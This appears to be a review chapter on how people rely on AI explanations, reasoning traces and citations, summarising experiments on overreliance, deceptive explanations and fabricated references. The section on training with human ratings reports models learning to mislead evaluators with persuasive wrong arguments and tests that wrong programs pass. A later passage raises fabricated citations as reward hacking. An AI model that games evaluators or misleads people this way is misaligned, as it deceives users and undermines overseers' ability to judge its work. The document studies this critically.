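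### When an explanation is easy to check

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations helped when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to check, such as by following a line through the maze to see whether it crossed a wall.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar benefit with written arguments. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the answers were right. People who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct answer. With the model's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and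 47.5%. People's overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's 60%.

This is a gain in discrimination, since people followed the model more when it was right and corrected it more when it was wrong. A logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. But ease of checking cannot fully explain the gain, because explanations by human experts should have been just as easy to check, and they helped much less, with 68.3% agreement and 36.2% correction. Each condition also had only 20 people, and even those who saw the model's explanations failed to correct more than half of its errors.

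The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which a person works out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They had 27 people answer, then see the AI's answer, and then see an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the image. Seeing the AI's answer raised average accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%. Perhaps checking a verbal explanation of overlapping shapes is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

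*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some further evidence that arguments can help. When a model's guess was wrong, people who saw arguments about the question were more accurate than people who saw none. But this analysis was exploratory, and the planned test of whether the effect depended on the guess being right was not significant. Some of the improvement also came from the model itself, which had argued for the right answer in 20 of the 72 conversations that led people to it despite a wrong guess.

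An explanation of the origin of silk is more like the visual puzzle than the logic question. The facts that would show that it is false are in a library or on another website, and the explanation doesn't make them easier to find.

### How well readers spot bad reasoning

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. In one, the model claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. When the explanation was consistent, 83.3% of participants accepted the wrong answer, compared with 69.7% when it was inconsistent.

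Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. ChatGPT happened to produce them for three questions, and people may have found those answers less plausible anyway. One question asked which mammals lay eggs, and some participants surely knew about the echidna. Even with the contradiction, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that the same paragraph refuted. Acceptance of wrong answers averaged 73.2% when Theta gave no explanation, so a contradiction may do little more than cancel the extra persuasion that an explanation provides.

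Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, deliberately added flaws to a model's reasoning. They gave the model 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had it reason step by step to a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning unchanged. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. Each of 800 participants saw one case, reported whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

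| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since people flagged 15.5% of the clean reasoning, some of the flags on flawed reasoning must have been luck. Treating the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.51 for contradictions, 1.44 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Readers were reasonably good at noticing statements that should not be there, and about half as good at noticing missing ones. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the ordinary reasoning of the six image-and-text models that Park and colleagues examined.

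These detection rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone directly about errors. The invented details were also unusually easy to spot because participants could compare the text with the image, whereas someone reading about Empress Zhilian has no image to check.

Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust a model because they agree with its verdict, even when its reasoning is flawed. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). But people who flagged an error tended to agree less (−0.29) and trust less (−0.45). These correlations could mean either that people who agreed with the verdict did not look for errors or that finding errors led people to disagree with it. Average agreement also fell by about 0.7 or 0.8 points when the reasoning contained a contradiction or invented information, so these flaws did matter to people who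 could see them. The conclusion fits missing steps best, since they lowered agreement by only 0.2 points.

The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced the odds that a reader would flag an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust stayed about the same. This estimate combines reasoning with and without errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to flag errors in general.

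### Reasons for believing a false label

In the experiments described so far, the wrong answers were mostly ordinary model mistakes. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much a misleading explanation adds to the effect of a misleading answer. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), making 23,840 judgments in total, about half on news headlines and half on trivia. After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. About half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated by having GPT-3, a model from 2020, complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because".

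Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, increasing each effect by a little under half. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry et al., 2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines and reports the same effects.

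The title of the 2024 version refers to another finding, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This does not establish that deceptive explanations are more persuasive arguments, because the researchers had not planned the test in advance and the limits of the rating scale may explain part of the gap. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but can move down by three after a deceptive one.

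Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their logic was invalid. Danry and colleagues counted an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without supporting the label. "This is true because mulberry trees grow in China" would be an invalid defense of the claim about the Hua Dynasty, since the trees would grow there under any dynasty. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations lowered belief by 0.35 compared with valid ones. For true headlines, the estimate was similar (−0.31) but less certain and not statistically significant. The two estimates are too similar to conclude that bad logic matters only for false headlines.

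Readers thus responded to whether a reason supported the claim, which is more than some accounts of mindless trust would predict. This protects them only from invalid arguments. A deceptive explanation can be logically valid but have false premises, and checking its logic would not reveal that.

People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the headline and the feedback, so a persuasive explanation may instead have made them feel knowledgeable. Scores on a test of resisting one's first intuition made no significant difference.

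The trivia half of the study deserves some caution. One of the examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its deceptive explanation says the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a participant who believed the "deceptive" explanation would have been correct. This error does not affect the effects described above, because they come from the headlines.

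### Showing the reasoning trace

Companies often present displayed reasoning as a way for users to judge whether an answer deserves trust. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this when people had good reason to disagree with the AI. In one phase, participants knew an important fact about each case, called personality fit, and researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Participants' final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time without displayed reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. When participants did not have this extra information, the figures were 88.7%, 90.0% and 90.7%.

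The increases are small, but they suggest that reasoning led people to give less weight to the one thing they knew that the AI did not. Length seems to have mattered little, since brief and extensive reasoning did not differ in effect. This seems inconsistent with the evidence that making more claims is more persuasive, though adding steps to an argument may not work like adding facts to a conversation.

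Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation. They recruited high school graduates, 25 per condition, and gave each of them eight math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the subject matter but could not solve the problems. R1 answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided defense of the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

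The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But every kind of explanation reduced the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of the answers a person judged to be right that were actually wrong. False trust was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation, 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations.

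False trust is a poor guide to how many wrong answers people accept, because it also falls when they accept more right ones. The share of wrong answers accepted follows from two other figures in the paper: recall, which is the share of right answers accepted, and accuracy, the share of all judgments that were correct. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives

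wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

With no explanation, recall was 60.9% and accuracy 53.8%, so people accepted 1 + 0.609 − 1.076 = 53.3% of wrong answers. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
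| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

(The paper also gives these acceptance rates directly, and they differ from the calculated ones by about a point at most.)

Discrimination was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, so these figures do not support the claim that only two-sided explanations helped. Discrimination was about as good with the full trace as with arguments on both sides, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those with traces accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those with two-sided explanations accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones.

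The data are too limited to support even this description. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for each acceptance rate and about 14 for the difference between two groups. Acceptance rates for two-sided explanations differed by 6 points from those for no explanation and by 11 points from those for one-sided explanations, and both differences are too small to separate from chance. Each value of d′ has a margin of error of about 0.35. Because each person judged several answers, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

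The clearest difference in the table is that the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points over no explanation. Its statistical significance would be borderline even if it were the only comparison, and it was one of many. Reliably detecting a 6-point difference in acceptance of wrong answers would take around 250 people per condition, ten times as many as this study had. The study is therefore compatible with two-sided explanations being the best option, and also with their making no difference.

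Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Confusing traces may have made participants doubt the answer, although harder problems could have produced both confusing traces and wrong answers.

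### Arguments on both sides

A two-sided explanation might help because it supplies objections that a reader who does not know the subject would struggle to think of. For example, if an explanation supporting a claim about the Hua dynasty also mentions that no standard list of Chinese dynasties includes it, the reader can look that up.

Showing arguments for and against an answer helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they find the case for the truth more convincing than the case for a falsehood. If a model can argue equally well for and against any answer, both sides will look equally strong whether the answer is right or wrong, and the reader will have no basis for choosing between them. She might become more cautious and accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

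Si and colleagues tested two-sided explanations in their fact-checking study. Showing people the model's arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but people did no better than with a search engine. Palod and colleagues' results are consistent with that modest benefit. Their participants accepted 68% of right answers when shown two-sided explanations, compared with 76% when shown reasoning traces. That would be a real drawback with a model that is usually right, but half of the answers in their experiment were wrong, which favors caution.

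### Training models on human ratings

How convincing a model's false explanations sound depends partly on how it was trained. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. If raters sometimes approve of a wrong answer because the argument for it is convincing, the training rewards the model for arguing convincingly even when it is wrong.

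*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They gave 35 paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes with the story, the question and the model's argument to decide which of two answers was correct. They tried two sources of ratings. They also trained a second small model to write programs, which ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test.

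| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models did not become noticeably more accurate, so people approved more of the models' work without good reason. The evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training, and spent slightly more time on the programs after it than before.

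The model's arguments lost the warning signs that readers rely on. Before the training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, and its invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence included plausible statistics and quotations. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because the statement and statistics supported it. The programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

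Later work has cast doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories short during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that predicted the ratings received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The problem was milder in the programming task, where the code cut short around a third of the task descriptions.

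Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, the one that used stories and general ratings. They restored the full stories, used a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above guessing. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would also have found the improved model's remaining errors more convincing. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

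The evaluators' judgments remain good evidence about readers. People with the story in front of them and money at stake accepted far more wrong answers once the arguments were consistent and the evidence looked real. The critique mainly changes the likely reason the model gave persuasive wrong answers. A model that could have found the right answer mostly learned to find it, but one without the necessary information learned to sound convincing. A chatbot that has to answer a question about an obscure dynasty may be in much the same position if it has no search tool and its training data contained little on the subject.

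## Citations that are fabricated, irrelevant or never opened

Many chatbots can now search the web before answering, and they attach links to what they write. A citation lets readers check a claim against its source, but it also makes the claim look well supported, even to someone who never opens the link. A citation is fabricated if the work, court case or web page it refers to does not exist, and unsupported if the source is real but does not back the claim.

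### Kinds of bad citation and how to detect them

Suppose a chatbot adds a citation to its sentence about Emperor Xianmu and the Hua Dynasty. The citation could be bad in at least four ways, which take different amounts of work to detect. (The sources in the table are invented.)

| Problem | Example | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A book called *Silk and Power under the Hua* | Open the link or search for the title |
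| The source is about something else | A museum page on Chinese porcelain | Open the page and skim it |
| The source is on the topic but lacks the claim | A history of silk that never mentions Xianmu | Search the whole source for the claim |
| The source contradicts the claim | A history of silk that names a different ruler | Find the right passage and compare it with the claim |

Fabricated citations are the easiest to detect, but a quick check can miss them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites Walters and Wilder's finding that fabricated references often combine a real author's name with an invented title. A reader who searches only for the author will find a genuine expert. A dead link does not prove fabrication, because real pages move or disappear. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch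 (2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed.

A contradiction between an answer and its source can be hard to notice even with the source open. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes two answers collected from Google's AI search in January 2024. One listed raising government spending and cutting taxes as ways to fight inflation, but these are ways to fight deflation, and the article it cited was called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The other said doctors recommend a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Both links led to real pages on nearly the right subject. To catch the errors, a reader would have had to notice one word in a title or compare two age ranges.

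A well-formed citation does not show that a model took a claim from the cited passage, just as a reasoning trace does not necessarily show how a model reached its answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss studied a model that writes from retrieved documents and found that its choice to add a citation does not always depend on where the statement came from.

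A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully established only 37.1% of its claims, but this rose to 85.1% when a second model searched the other text Claude had read for the missing evidence. A source can also be wrong even when it fully supports the claim that cites it.

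### How often citations are bad

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from OpenAI models and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still fabricate references when they have to work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses and got every detail of the reference right in only 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly one in five of the references it gave must have been fabricated.

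Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models without search, on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The fabricated share was 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, 28.9% for DeepSeek V3.1, 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little too high, because a web search for 75 of the references that Naser's software had counted as fabricated found that 8 were real. Naser did not test the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model fabricated more when the prompt asked for recent works than when it asked for foundational ones. Longer reasoning may help, as *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports for one newer model.

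Fabricated references differ from real ones in ways that software can partly detect. Naser trained a simple program on only the text of the references. Given a random fabricated reference and a random real one, it ranked the fabricated one as more suspect about 88% of the time. References that at least three models gave independently were real 95.6% of the time. It is unknown whether people can notice the same signs.

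Fabrication is less common with web search. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems and estimated that 3.0% of the links from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had probably never existed. The share was 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, and 13.3% for the equivalent mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's reports averaged 113 links, so a typical one would contain about 15 fabricated links, though some of these may have been real pages that a web archive never saved. Fabricated links seem fairly easy to prevent. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, confirmed dead links fell below 1% of the total.

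Making sure that a real page supports the claim is harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. Software tested whether each link worked, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
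|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of the linked pages supported the claims they were cited for. A reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject learns very little about whether the claim is true.

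The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge rated relevance from only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If it rated support from the same extract, it would have missed any evidence further down. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that truncating sources this way inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

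Other audits found lower but still high rates. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that almost all of the biomedical citations it examined existed, but that 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims. The judge used in that audit read only titles and abstracts, so it may also have missed some support. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. The true rate for current models is uncertain, but in all of these audits unsupported citations were much more common than nonexistent ones. Search seems to have removed many of the errors that readers could catch by clicking a link, but not those they could catch only by reading the source carefully.

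More searching can also make citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. With at most 2 uses, sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 uses, those figures fell to 17% and 58%, while the shares of links that worked and pages that were on topic stayed above 92%. Readers who take a long list of sources as a sign of careful research may therefore be most misled by the longest reports.

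### How references affect trust

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults the answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Six groups of about 800 people saw the same text from Google's AI search, and only the presentation differed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend. Li and Aral averaged the first five ratings into a trust score, after reversing the one for bias. The table compares five of the groups with the sixth, which saw the plain text and knew that AI had written it.

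| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text as an ordinary search result, described as not written by AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colors marking more and less certain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| A description of how Google's AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

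References raised trust, but by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is probably real, because when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times, only 3% of the reshuffles produced an effect that large. The same test gave 27% for the difference in trust between AI answers and ordinary search results, so the experiment is weak evidence for the paper's claim that people trust AI search less. There is stronger evidence for the difference in willingness to share, where the figure was 2.4%.

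For seven of the nine queries, the researchers randomly gave people in the reference group either a version with valid links or one with a single bad link. The bad link was broken in five of the queries and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Including a bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The paper's best-known finding, that references increase trust whether or not they are valid, is based on this comparison.

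Participants saw only one bad link among good ones, so the finding may not apply to answers whose references are all fabricated. The margin of error for irrelevant pages alone is about 0.13 points, which is larger than the whole effect of having references, so the experiment cannot show whether people respond to irrelevant sources. The text was also the same in both versions, and a broken link does not make a correct statement false, so people who still trusted the answer were not necessarily making a mistake.

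People in the reference group spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more often. The researchers counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales, so the counts don't measure how many people opened a source. References raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology.

In the group that saw colors, orange marked statements that conflicted with other evidence online, and green marked statements with valid references. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange. Li and Aral conclude that such highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but their estimates do not support this. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colors. If the two versions were equally common, the average effect of −0.157 splits as follows:

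both colors: −0.157 + 0.338/2 = +0.01

orange only: −0.157 − 0.338/2 = −0.33

Nearly all of the loss thus came from answers that carried only warnings. It was reasonable for people to trust those answers less, since the orange statements conflicted with other evidence. Nobody saw green alone, so we can't tell from this experiment what signs of high confidence do by themselves.

User feedback had almost no effect on trust on average because high and low approval figures had opposite effects. Some answers showed a high figure, between 65% and 95%, and others a low one, between 5% and 35%. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low figures. The results imply that high figures raised trust by about 0.12 points, at least as much as references did, although the researchers had chosen the figures at random. The description of how Google's AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses, made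 no difference to trust on average.

### Few readers look at the sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each participant received answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants received valid citations, which were pages Google returned when the researchers searched for the answer. Others received random pages from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw its web address only when they moved the mouse over it.

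On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other traits, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, and so only 0.13 points higher than with none. With standard errors of about 0.09 on both estimates, that 0.13 could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract states that citations increased trust even when they were random. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

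Participants looked at the address of at least one source for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. An address does not show what the page contains, so they must have read a source for even fewer answers. People given five citations were more likely to look at least once (59 of 101) than people given one (24 of 96). Nothing depended on whether the answers were right, and people who need a correct answer may look more often.

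People trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones. This is hard to explain, because they rarely checked the citations and could not tell the two kinds apart without looking. If the whole gap came from the tenth of answers that people checked, trust in those answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, roughly half a point below the overall averages for cited answers. Discovering a random citation also did not significantly lower people's trust in later answers. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups of people.

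When people had checked a random citation, their average trust rating for the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing the address may not have lowered anyone's trust, since people who trusted an answer less were more likely to check it and may have given it a low rating anyway.

### What people prefer when they compare answers

Trust ratings are one way to measure the appeal of citations. Another is to let people choose between two answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where users asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. In seven weeks they collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models. To estimate how features of an answer related to the votes, they used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise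 choices into scores:

log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + β(x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>)

Here s is the general strength of each model, x is a feature such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. An automated check classified each citation in about 800 conversations as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. At either value, an answer with a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale would win about 57% of otherwise even contests. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because users noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure.

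These correlations do not show that irrelevant citations led users to vote for an answer. An answer with more claims will usually have more citations of every kind, and users may have liked the extra information. Longer answers also tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.33. People voted on whole answers, so a user could have preferred one for its content without looking at its citations. Still, if many users had been opening the sources and penalizing irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would probably be further apart.

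Experts, by contrast, appear to prefer answers with fewer and more varied citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. For each standard deviation of difference, an answer with more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, and one with more varied citations was 1.8 points more likely. A set of 169 choices by people with PhD-level training showed the same pattern, with effects of −6.5 and +11.7 points.

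The preference for fewer citations depends on how Hou and colleagues measured variety. They used the Shannon index,

−Σ p<sub>i</sub> log₂ p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2. An answer that cites the same four sources twice each also scores 2, but has eight citations. Because the analysis holds variety constant, a preference for fewer citations is largely a dislike of citing the same sources again and again. Miroyan and colleagues counted citations without separating variety from repetition, so their result can be true as well.

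In the smaller set, judges also penalized mismatched citations, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch is a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no number refers to. Readers can see a mismatch without opening a source, so the result does not show that the judges caught sources that failed to support a claim. In both studies, people responded to the number and appearance of citations, but neither study shows that they responded to what the sources contained.

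Such preferences matter because training on human ratings can reward whatever convinces the raters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test whether this encourages fabricated citations, which look as good as real ones to any evaluator who does not check them. Replacing human evaluators with AI models may not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues altered reference lists and asked four models to choose between answers. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the models clearly less likely to choose an answer, but attaching the links to the wrong titles changed their choices by only 2 to 4 points.

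### When sources help

These findings can be reconciled with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Their sources were real pages on the question, which participants could open before answering. They also measured whether people adopted the wrong answer, while the studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted an answer. Someone can rate an answer higher because it has links and still reject it after opening one.

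In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested how accurate information about sources affects which answers people trust. They recruited 21 online workers to compare pairs of answers. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, and the other on weaker passages or only on what the model had learned in training. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing truthful notes about both. For some pairs, the notes listed the passages supporting the better answer and described the other as having "no traceable origin". For others, they listed what the weaker answer had left out.

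Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. The notes nearly identified the better answer, so this was not a hard test, and 21 people is a small sample. But the result suggests that people will use information about sources when it reflects the quality of an answer. Some participants dismissed the sources on questions of opinion, where they saw no need for them.

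In that experiment, only the better answers had sources. When a chatbot adds links to nearly every answer, readers have to open the links to learn anything from them.

### Fabricated references in courts and research papers

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, in which one of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions it had invented were real. The airline's lawyers exposed the fabrications when they could not find the decisions. Many similar cases have followed, and by late 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held several hundred court decisions that deal with fabricated AI material.

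Fabricated references are also becoming more common in research papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from early 2026. Zhao and colleagues examined four other large collections and estimated that papers from 2025 contained about 147,000 hallucinated references. Part of the difference in scale comes from Zhao and colleagues' method, which measures the increase since before AI models came into use in cited titles that databases cannot match.

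Computer science has the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. The proceedings of one computing education conference contained 3 fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

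Because most references are real, even a low rate of false flags can inflate counts like these. If 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated, a program that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones will flag about 114 references, of which 100 are real. For *Testing Our Foundations*, the researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own earlier claim that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research were fabricated. The correct figure was about 0.14%, and the other references were flagged because of errors in how the software extracted and classified them.

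Even accurate counts of fabricated citations do not measure how often people are fooled. Charlotin's database contains only cases that a court addressed, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing. A fabricated reference in a paper also does not show that the author believed anything false. The author may have pasted in a list without reading it, and the sentence that cites the reference may be true.

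For research papers, the share with a fabricated reference is the product of three quantities:

share of papers whose authors took references from a model × chance that these included a fabrication × chance that the authors missed it

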